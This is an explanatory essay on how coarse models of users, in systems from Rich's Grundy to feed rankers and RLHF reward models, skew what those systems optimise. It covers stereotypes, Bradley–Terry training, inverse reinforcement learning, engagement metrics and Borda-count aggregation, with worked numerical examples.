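# How coarse models of human users shape what an assistant optimizes for

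## What a user model is and how it enters the objective

A user model is whatever a system stores, infers or assumes about the person it serves and uses to choose its output. Recommender systems, which pick the videos, posts or products that someone sees, depend on one, and so do AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Neither can observe directly what a person wants, so each relies on a simplified model of the person and chooses the output that scores best under it. The model is coarse when it treats people who differ in relevant ways as the same, or replaces a person's real behaviour with a simple rule. The system's scores can then keep improving without any benefit to the person.

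Grundy, a program that recommended novels, was one of the earliest to build a model of its user. The computer scientist Elaine Rich described it in *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979). She wanted Grundy to form an impression of a person from a few clues, suggest something, and adjust, as a good librarian does with a stranger.

Grundy described a reader by facets, which were single traits such as piety, education or tolerance for violence. Simple numerical facets ran from −5 to +5, and every facet value had a confidence rating between 0 and 1000. Rich used "stereotype" as a technical term for a set of facet values that tend to occur together. The SPORTS-PERSON stereotype, for instance, set taste for thrills at 5 (rating 700), romance at −5 (rating 500) and education at −2 (rating 500). A trigger was a cue that activated a stereotype, and it had its own rating. If a reader said he did not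 watch television, the trigger activated NON-TV-PERSON with a rating of 800, which implied that he was probably educated and serious, though Rich noted beside the entry that he might just be unable to afford a television.

The program assigned every new user the stereotype ANY-PERSON, a set of middling values with ratings so low that anything more specific would override them. When stereotypes gave different numbers for the same trait, it averaged them, weighted by their ratings. It also recorded the reasons for each value, so it could trace a bad recommendation to a bad assumption.

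Rich printed a session between the program Grundy and a user called John Greene. His first name alone triggered the MAN stereotype, which gave him a fairly high tolerance for violence and suffering, a liking for thrills, suspense and fast plots, and a negative interest in romance. Greene then typed some words that he thought described him. Grundy inferred liberal politics and an interest in religious questions from "Jewish", and because of the politics it recommended *Earth Angels*, a novel about a Catholic girl who enters a convent and backs out days before her final vows. Greene said no. Grundy asked whether the problem was the depth of the characters, then the romance, then the politics, and finally the relationship of man to God, which did not interest him. It corrected that facet. The word "eccentric" led to better suggestions. Grundy recommended *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*,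 which Greene had already read and liked, and *The Crying of Lot 49*, which he thought sounded good.

Twenty-three people took part in the test. With the user model switched on, users called 102 of Grundy's suggestions good and 39 bad. When the books were picked at random, they called 54 good and 60 bad. *Users are individuals* (Rich, 1983) later reported these results as 72% and 47% good. The gain is large, but "good" meant only that a user who had heard a few facts about a book said he might like it. Grundy used the model to choose both the book and those facts, while in the control condition both were random. Some of the 25-point gain may therefore come from better-chosen facts rather than better-chosen books, and the test cannot separate the two effects.

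Grundy also revised its stereotypes as it went. When a user's reaction bore on a predicted value, the program computed

new value = (K × old value + observed value) / (K + 1)

with a constant K large enough that no single reader could swing the result. MAN, the most heavily used stereotype, started out with high values for fast plots and suspense, and both fell considerably. Rich had written it with American men in general in mind, but the men who actually sat down at the terminal were all university faculty and graduate students, who leaned towards philosophy. Rich found this encouraging, since it meant that a designer could start from rough guesses. That seems right as far as it goes. But the formula moves a stereotype towards the average of the men who use the program, and a professor who did love thrillers would have started with a worse model after the correction than before it.

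User 22 fitted three stereotypes, Scientist, Artist and Contemplative. All three predicted an interest in the conflict between art and science, but he said he was definitely not interested. Grundy had correctly made the same prediction for nine other people. Rich took the case as a reminder that a stereotype expresses a tendency. The case also exposes a weakness in the arithmetic. Grundy's confidence rose when stereotypes agreed, so this wrong prediction was probably among those it made with the most confidence. Nine out of ten is also less impressive than it looks, because Rich didn't report how many of the other thirteen users, in a group of academics, were interested in art and science too.

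Rich sorted user models along three lines. First, a model can describe one canonical user or many individuals. A game-playing program that expects its opponent always to find the best move has a canonical model. Second, the user or the designer can state the model's contents, or the system can infer them from behaviour. Rich preferred inference, partly because people do not want to fill in a questionnaire before they start and partly because psychologists had found that people describe themselves unreliably. Third, a model can hold long-term facts, such as expertise or taste, or short-term ones, such as the user's current goal. Rich gives the example of a customer who asks a ticket clerk the price of a ticket to New York and then asks when the next plane is. The clerk infers that the customer wants to fly and, because the 6:53 is full, offers the 8:04. The next day the same customer may be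 at the airport to meet somebody, and the same question will need a different answer.

Kass and Finin objected in *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems* (1988) that the distinction between stated and inferred information confuses how a user model gets its contents with whether those contents can change during a session. The objection is stronger now because assistants rewrite facts that their users once stated.

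### Where present-day systems keep a user model

Kass and Finin defined a user model broadly enough to include knowledge that is only implicit in a system's design. They wrote that even a FORTRAN compiler has a user model in this sense, but set such models aside as not very interesting. That judgement now looks wrong, because a present-day system can hold a user model in at least five places, and in most of them nobody wrote it down.

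The stored profile is the kind of user model most like Grundy's file on John Greene. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from 2024, mostly took notes when a user gave it a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. Since April 2025 a background process has compiled the profile from past conversations, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a 2026 version that does so on a larger scale. Depending on plan and region, the sources can include files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The profile now contains ChatGPT's inferences as well as what users told it. Grundy stored a justification beside every entry, but according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, OpenAI acknowledges that the summary page available to users may not show the whole profile.

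A recommender usually keeps numbers instead of sentences. One neural network turns a person's history into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers; a second network does the same for each item; and the system retrieves the items whose vectors lie closest to the user's. X (2026) describes this arrangement for finding posts from accounts that a user does not follow. A further model then predicts how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, lingering, blocking and reporting, and the feed ranks posts chiefly by

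final score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

with negative weights for actions such as blocking. Here the user model enters the objective in plain sight. Each probability is a prediction about the modelled user, and the system favours the posts that make the sum large. The sum has no term for whether the reader was glad of the time spent.

User models take less visible forms in language models. A reward model, which scores answers during training, implicitly represents a rater whose preferences match its scores. During a conversation, the language model may also infer the user's age, sex or education from their wording and encode the guess in its internal activations. Researchers look for such guesses with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict an attribute from the activations.

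Finally, a system can run its user model as a simulated user. Kass and Finin called this the prescriptive use of a user model. Their example was HAM-ANS, a program that answered questions about hotel rooms. It ran its shortened replies through its own language-interpreting component to check that a customer would not misread them. Developers now often use a language model to simulate the user in tests or training.

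### How an average rater becomes an objective

The person described by the reward model is the hardest to see. A newly built language model continues text in the style of its training data, which doesn't necessarily make it answer well. To correct this, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Automated judges can also make these choices. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to score answers in a way that reproduces the choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

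To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance of preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

Here x is the prompt and r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

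If the language model then chased the score without restraint, it would tend to drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model, which they call the reference policy (a policy is the set of probabilities with which a model produces each possible answer). The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The policy that maximizes score minus penalty has an exact form:

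π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Training multiplies the probability that the reference policy π₀ gives each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. The smaller β is, the further the reward can move the model from π₀.

When β is small, the trained model can give one answer almost every time even if only a narrow majority of raters prefer it. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer one answer and 45% another, and that the starting model produces the two equally often. The Bradley–Terry gap between them is ln(55/45), about 0.2. With β at 1, the ideal trained model gives the majority's answer 55% of the time, matching the raters' split. With β at 0.1 it does so 88% of the time, and with β at 0.05, 98%.

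The function r(x, y) takes only a prompt and an answer. Unless the prompt reveals who is asking, an answer gets the same score whether the user is a nurse or a frightened patient. In training, the system therefore serves a composite of the raters, a canonical user in Rich's sense, whose preferences may not match those of any individual rater.

### Four ways a coarse model misdirects optimization

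A system may use a wrong rule to infer what people want from their behaviour. Grundy's television trigger is a small example, since it treats poverty as a sign of seriousness. Every weight in a feed's score carries the same risk, because someone may linger over a post out of interest, disgust or confusion.

A system may lose distinctions between people, as a reward model does when it pools its raters, or between one person's several interests. *Synergizing Implicit and Explicit User Interests* (Fan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the second problem in Pinterest's home feed. A user's dominant interests tended to overwhelm the single vector representing that user, and in one case the top recommendations missed food and education although the user had saved posts on both. *TokenMinds* (Liu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at YouTube, where a single pooled vector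 would average out distinct interests. The replacement adds separate tokens for separate interests and has run on all YouTube traffic for more than nine months. Both papers report gains in live tests, which suggests that the lost distinctions mattered to what people watched and saved.

A system may also fill in details that the person never supplied. X infers a gender for users who have not stated one, using their profile and activity. In a November 2023 survey, Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues asked such users to look up their label (*User perceptions of misgendering algorithms*, 2025). The label was wrong according to 13% of the women, 7% of the men, and 40% of the 86 respondents classed as non-cisgender. For some in this last group, neither of the two available labels could have been right. X's feed may also use an inferred gender. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*,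 the developer Mehmet Aras reports that X's released code includes a step that attaches an inferred gender and a confidence score to a user's request, much as Grundy did with the name John. The code does not show what the feed does with this information.

Finally, a system may assume that people don't change. In an example from OpenAI, a user mentions being in Singapore and needing dinner, flies home, and later asks for take-out that is still open. An assistant with a stale memory lists all-night prata shops in Singapore. OpenAI's newer memory system rewrites such entries as dates pass. Tastes and beliefs also change, but with no date attached, and a system's own suggestions can change them. Rich noticed a mild form of this feedback in Grundy, where early inferences steered the later questions and so had more influence than later inferences.

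### When a guess is worse than no guess

None of this means that a coarse model always does harm. Suppose that a system serves two equally common types of user and can give one of three answers, worth the following amounts to each type:

| Answer | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With no information about the individual, the best choice is C, which averages 6. A system that guesses the user's type and gives A or B accordingly scores 10 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. If it is right with probability p, it averages 10p, so guessing beats C only when p is greater than 60%.

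If the user model is right about the user's type 80% of the time, the average rises to 8. At 55% it is still better than a coin toss, but the average is 5.5, which is worse than having no individual model. A wrong label does no harm when both types need the same answer, such as the time of a train. The accuracy needed also depends on what the answers are worth. If a wrong answer scored -10 instead of 0, the label would have to be right more than 80% of the time to beat C. If C were worth only 4, labels with 50% accuracy or better would beat it.

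Rich argued that a system built on stereotypes "will do no worse" than one with a canonical user, because it can always fall back on its most general stereotype. As the example shows, this requires an accurate estimate of p. A system that has one gives C whenever p is below 60%, so the extra information can only help on average. A system that estimates p at 80% when it is really 55% always gives A or B, and averages 5.5 instead of the 8 it predicts. Rich based Grundy's initial ratings on intuition rather than data, so nothing guaranteed that the system would fall back when it should.

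OpenAI has built a fallback of this sort into ChatGPT's age prediction, which estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The signals include the age of the account, the times of day when the person is active, patterns of use and any stated age. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system applies the more restrictive teenage settings when it is not confident. An adult can undo a mistake by proving their age with a selfie. Like C, this choice avoids the worst error, but it is not equally good for everyone, because some adults get settings meant for teenagers. A later estimate can also move an account from the adult version to the teenage one, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

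An average can hide a loss to one group of users. Suppose the guess is right 90% of the time for type 1 and 50% for type 2. The overall accuracy is 70%, which is above the threshold, and the average payoff is 7. But type 1 users average 9 while type 2 users average 5, less than the 6 that everyone would have got from C. An evaluation that reported only the overall average would show an improvement. Error rates do differ between groups in practice, as they did between women and men in the survey by Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues.

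RLHF also fails to favor C in this example. Suppose raters of both types compare the answers in pairs, each picking the one worth more to them. The two types disagree on every pair, so every vote is tied, and a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the pooled votes gives all three answers the same score. This follows from a general theorem that such scores track a kind of vote count, not average benefit. With equal rewards, the formula for the trained policy returns the starting model unchanged. If that model gave each answer a third of the time, users would average 5.3, although C would have given them 6. The votes record which answer each rater preferred but not by how much, so they miss that type 1 gains 4 from getting A instead of C while type 2 loses 6.

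## Inferring what people want from what they do

Raters in RLHF know they are being asked what they prefer, but a recommendation feed has to rely mostly on behaviour, such as a person opening a video, watching it for eleven minutes and leaving. Estimating what the person wants from that record requires an assumption about how wants lead to actions. If the assumption is wrong, more behaviour of the same kind may not reveal the error.

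Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a general method for inferring what people want from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a program searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. In IRL, the program observes behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. A feed that treats a click as a sign of interest makes the same kind of inference more crudely.

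The simplest assumption is that people always take the best available action, but a single slip would refute it. Researchers therefore usually assume Boltzmann rationality:

P(action a in situation s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the value to the person of taking action a, including whatever it leads to later. The constant β, which is unrelated to the penalty constant in RLHF, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, the rule has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, except that β multiplies the difference in value. When β is 0, the person chooses at random. The rule assumes that people make mistakes at random and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so it doesn't fit somebody who makes the same serious mistake every day.

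### Good predictions and wrong values

In an essay for the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans described how inverse reinforcement learning can predict people's actions well and still get their values wrong. Training pushes a model towards correct predictions of actions. Nobody observes the values directly, so training corrects the model's errors about them only when those errors make its predictions worse.

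Some errors come from a wrong assumption about what the person knows. If someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, a program that assumes he knew it was closed will conclude that he wanted a walk rather than a drink. If someone else keeps forgetting her passwords, a program that assumes she remembers them may infer that she likes resetting them.

Other errors come from long-term plans. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person simply enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could get all 100 right, but a small mistake about how the work serves the goal may lower its accuracy below 99%, making the wrong model the better predictor. Steinhardt and Evans accept that the way a person studies could help show that they are studying for something, but they point to language modelling,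 where simple models that ignored grammatical structure had predicted the next word better than models built around it. Online records add a further difficulty because they may show a student reading Wikipedia every evening but not the exam and the internship that the reading was for.

The most detailed example is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, at a cost of 1, or waits, at no cost. If she works, she later receives a reward R for finishing, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. After the ninth day, she can no longer get the reward. The program uses her choices to estimate R, which measures how much she cares about the task. Alice waits for eight days and works on the ninth.

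A perfectly rational Alice would work on the first day or not at all, since delay only makes her worse off. The program first modeled her as optimal apart from random noise of unknown size. After she had waited six days, it inferred with high confidence that R was less than 1, meaning that finishing was not worth the effort to her. Six days of waiting would be unsurprising if that were true. If finishing were worth the effort, working today would be slightly better than waiting, so under the model she would have at most an even chance of waiting on any one day, and at most 1 chance in 64 of waiting all six.

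Then Alice did the work, and the estimate of R returned to roughly its value before the first day. The model could fit the whole sequence only by treating her choices as more or less random, and random choices give no information about what a person wants. An assistant relying on this model would probably have stopped reminding her about the paper by day six.

A second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people value things less when they are delayed, with the steepest drop over the first short delay. Suppose Alice divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + t, R is 4, and the reward arrives two days after she works. Working today is then worth 4/3 − 1, or about 0.33, while working tomorrow is worth 4/4 − 1/2, or 0.5. So she puts it off, and the next day she faces the same calculation. On the ninth day she can't put it off any longer, so she works, because 0.33 is better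 than nothing. With this possibility included, the program never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

The second model did better because Steinhardt and Evans already knew which bias to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a program can't work out both a person's wants and their biases without further assumptions, however much behaviour it observes.

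A person can be modelled as a reward function R, which contains the person's wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and bias. An observer sees only the policy π, which is what the person does in each situation. Any pair for which p(R) = π explains the behaviour perfectly. Every possible reward function belongs to such a pair, because there is a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

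Several such pairs fit Alice:

| How Alice decides | What she wants | How to help her |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the best action each day | To wait for eight days and work on the ninth | Leave her alone |
| She takes the worst action each day | The opposite of what she does each day | Get her to do the opposite |
| Her wants have no effect on her actions | Nothing | Anything will do |
| She gives too much weight to today | To have finished the task | Help her start early |

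All four rows predict the same nine days but imply different things about what would be good for her. More data would not settle the matter, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows the policy completely. A program also cannot avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem showing that, whatever a program does, some reward function makes its regret (the gap between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved) at least half of the worst possible.

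Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't pick out the sensible account here. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The accounts in the first three rows need only a few instructions beyond a description of the behaviour. The fourth must also describe Alice's bias, and a realistic account of a person would need a great many details of this kind, such as why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claim that any sensible account must be longer than the silly ones is a well-argued conjecture. A related proof shows that, in any reasonable programming language, reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function adds almost no length. So every sensible account has a rival of about the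 same length in which the person wants the exact opposite.

The theorem still formally applies if the program asks Alice what she wants, because her answer is one more piece of behaviour. The program still has to make what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, such as "people usually mean what they say when they have had time to think". They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must share some normative assumptions. The theorem rules out inferring wants from behaviour without any such assumptions, but it doesn't establish how well a program could do with a few good ones.

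### How much error the inference can tolerate

Any assumption simple enough to use will be somewhat wrong about real people. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that the true process lies outside the family of models that the program is fitting. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the standard choice models still allow the program to infer an acceptable reward function. Their lenient test requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, while their strict test requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

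The assumption that people are perfectly optimal tolerates no error on either test. On the lenient test, Boltzmann rationality leads to the correct optimal policies whenever a person takes the best actions most often and every other action at least sometimes, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. On the strict test, it tolerates only a wrong value of β. A third standard model, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people give up some reward to keep their choices varied. On the strict test, it tolerates only a wrong estimate of how much they give up.

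None of the three models is robust to a wrong assumption about how heavily people discount the future or how actions lead to outcomes, except in trivial settings where actions don't affect what happens next. The examples above involve similar mistakes, since Alice's discounting was unusual and the man at the cafe was wrong about where his walk would lead. Alice also fails the condition that makes Boltzmann rationality robust, because she took the worse action on eight days out of nine.

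Skalse and Abate's first framework classifies inferred reward functions only as right or wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measured the size of the error. Their first theorem shows that when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a wheel, the squared error in the inferred reward can exceed half its maximum even if the person differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model. But the proof requires the person's behaviour to differ from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

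The second theorem is more hopeful:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average gap between the true and assumed policies

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the person encounters. If the bound applies, a better model of human choice guarantees a smaller maximum error. The bound assumes that only one reward function fits the data best and that both policies are "strongly log-concave", with c measuring how strongly. Hong and colleagues explain the second condition with an ice cream example, in which someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. They also give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

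Their experiments were encouraging. In small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, modest biases led to only small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards the way these people played. In that game, however, the program had to infer only one number, the horizontal position of the landing pad, and what a person wants from a feed or an assistant is far more complicated.

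Skalse and Abate (2024) were much more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They objected to how Hong and colleagues measured distance between reward functions. Under that measure, multiplying every reward by 1,000 counts as a huge error, even though it doesn't change what a person should do. Two reward functions with tiny values and opposite signs count as almost identical, even though they make opposite behaviour optimal. Skalse and Abate also objected that several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity holds.

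The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because a linear bound can still be a very loose one. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues bound the gap between policies by a multiple of

|γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the true and assumed discount factors, the weights on a reward one step later. If they are 0.98 and 0.99, the fraction is already 50. An error of 0.01 in an assumption about patience could therefore leave a lot of room for error in the reward. Improving the choice model is still worthwhile, but being nearly right about discounting gives little protection.

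Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021) compared the harm done by a bias with the harm done by ignoring it. When the program was given a simulated person's bias, the bias sometimes hindered the inference and sometimes helped. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality hurt the inference far more than the biases did. In one grid world, a short-sighted person could see only the nearer of two rewards and went to it. The program that assumed Boltzmann rationality inferred that the other reward could not be much better.

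### When time spent is a bad guide

Online platforms make a similar assumption when they treat time spent as a measure of what people want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. In their model, the platform's sole aim is to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

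In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, which they call the moreishness of the content. If it does, the user continues without thinking; otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. With each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

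The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W on each. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self continues for p/(1 − p) more items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. If the user visits at all, this gives

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to visit, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. Take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and let the platform make its content more moreish without making it any better:

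| Moreishness p | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

From the first row to the fourth, engagement rises steadily while the user's benefit falls by 90%. Engagement peaks at 15 items, when p is 10/11 and the visit is worth nothing to the user. If p rises any further, the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever only moreishness varies. The number of items viewed does not reveal the problem, because a user with p = 0 and q = 8/9 would also view nine items but would gain 18 from them, rather than the 6 in the third row.

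Moreish content is not always bad, because it is often more enjoyable too. If v rises with p in the example, so that v = 3 + p, the user's benefit first grows to about 11.5 when p is 0.55. Engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.94, but by then the benefit has fallen back to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in the general case, when the content that maximizes engagement is not the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds the user's interest longer while giving less value per item. A long series of instructional videos where one short video would do is an example of the second. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing benefit. A platform could check which case applies by surveying users after their visits. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls,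 the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

The model counts only the reflective self's interests as the user's welfare, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It also assumes that users correctly predict how much an average visit will benefit them, so that benefit never falls below zero. People who underestimate how long they will stay could end up worse off than if they had never visited.

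### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how far what people engage with on a real platform differs from what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order, including on whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

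Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely the ratings varied. Among political tweets, however, they liked the algorithm's choices less, by 0.18 SD. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD), and left readers with a worse opinion of those opponents (0.17 SD).

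These results show a problem with political tweets, where one would expect anger to produce engagement, but they don't support the popular idea that engagement ranking generally shows people things they don't want. Still, the overall preference for the algorithm's choices was very small, considering that Twitter's own experiments found that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The sample came from a crowd-working site and was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

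Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, examined which behaviour misleads the ranking. In autumn 2024 they collected feeds from 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter), used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values users said they held. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified had a slight negative correlation with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

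Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies barely did, and for Democrats the correlation between replies and values was slightly negative. People may often reply in order to disagree. Code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so the ranking may have treated arguments as strong evidence of interest. This explanation is plausible but needs a causal test, and the data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

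Both audits use what people say as the standard, and there are good reasons to doubt that standard. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than statements, because statements may not predict what people do and may reflect what they think a researcher wants to hear. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions can change how people describe their values.

The way researchers measure preferences can also create part of the gap. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults had one minute to scroll through eight posts, with a timer running and instructions to react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among the posts to show what they wanted more of. The researchers recorded a gap when someone had engaged with low-quality news but gave that type of content at most one coin. But the first task encouraged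 impulsive choices, and with only ten coins to divide, participants who gave a type of content one coin might just have wanted other things more.

Following stated wants can also have drawbacks. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by what that person had said about them. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed contained fewer tweets from the other political side. The drop in hostility was almost entirely in hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The result might change with a larger pool of tweets, since half of this one came from the engagement ranking. But it suggests that some political bias is a considered preference, which a system would reproduce even if it inferred people's wants perfectly.

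Many platforms already combine the two kinds of evidence by training models to predict survey answers and adding those predictions to the ranking. According to a workshop of experts from seven platforms, cited by Milli and colleagues, this can make users more likely to keep coming back. But survey answers are scarce compared with clicks, so a platform must predict most of them, largely from behaviour.

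## What is lost when people are compressed into one score or a short vector

Even a system that interpreted every click and vote correctly would have to store what it learned in a limited form. A recommender usually scores an item by the dot product u · v of the user's vector u and the item's vector v, multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results. This lets people differ in taste, but only in as many independent ways as the vector has entries. An RLHF reward model is the extreme case, in which every user has the same u and is therefore treated as having the same tastes.

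### How reward training counts votes

When raters disagree, no single set of scores can reproduce all their choices, so training has to reach some compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count. This is an old voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter places below it. For an answer a, with n candidate answers in all,

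Borda count of a = (1/n) × Σ p(a, b), summed over all answers b

where p(a, b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b. An answer counts as a tie with itself, so p(a, a) is ½. An answer that nearly everyone prefers to everything else has a count close to 1.

The reason is visible in the condition that training satisfies once it has found the best fit. For every answer, the number of wins that the reward model predicts must equal the number of wins in the data:

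Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = Σ p(a, b)

The left side increases with r(a), so an answer with more wins must have a higher score, regardless of who preferred it or how strongly.

The proof assumes unlimited data, in which raters compare every pair of answers equally often, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models also have to generalize from one prompt to another, so the theorem describes an ideal version of the process, but it still shows what the process optimizes for. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers end up with this voting rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

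The Borda count of an answer also equals its average percentile in the raters' rankings, so training replaces how much a person values an answer with where that person ranks it. Sometimes nothing important is lost. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ranking answers by Borda count gives the same order as ranking them by average value when individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same reasonable distribution for every answer, as they would if all raters wanted the same thing and made random errors of judgement. The guarantee fails when some answers divide people more than others.

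### When a strong preference loses to a weak one

Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer answer x, which is worth 1 to them, and the other 40% strongly prefer answer y, which is worth 10 to them. Each group gets 0 from the other answer. On average, x is worth 0.6 and y is worth 4. If every rater votes for the answer they prefer, x gets 60% of the votes, and its fitted reward is higher than y's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This gap would be the same if y were worth 1,000 to the minority.

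With equal starting odds and the RLHF penalty constant β at 0.1, optimization raises the odds in favour of x to 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. The 60/40 split among raters becomes a 98/2 split in the model's answers. The average value users get falls from 2.3 with the starting model to less than 0.7 after training.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical case with the same structure. A company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but the students who needed the information to tell whether they could afford college lose a great deal.

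Suppose that answer a is worth 0 to every rater, while answer b is worth 3 to half of them and −1 to the rest. The average value of b is 1, so b is the better answer. If b is instead worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the rest, its average is −1 and a is better. The votes split equally between a and b in both cases, so no method that uses only these votes can tell the cases apart, however many votes are collected.

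It is less clear that a system ought to maximize average value. Averaging assumes that one person's 10 is ten times another person's 1, and nobody can tell from their behaviour whether it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Counting votes gives some protection against this, but a reward model that does so discounts the strong preferences of students who need a grant as well as those of fanatics.

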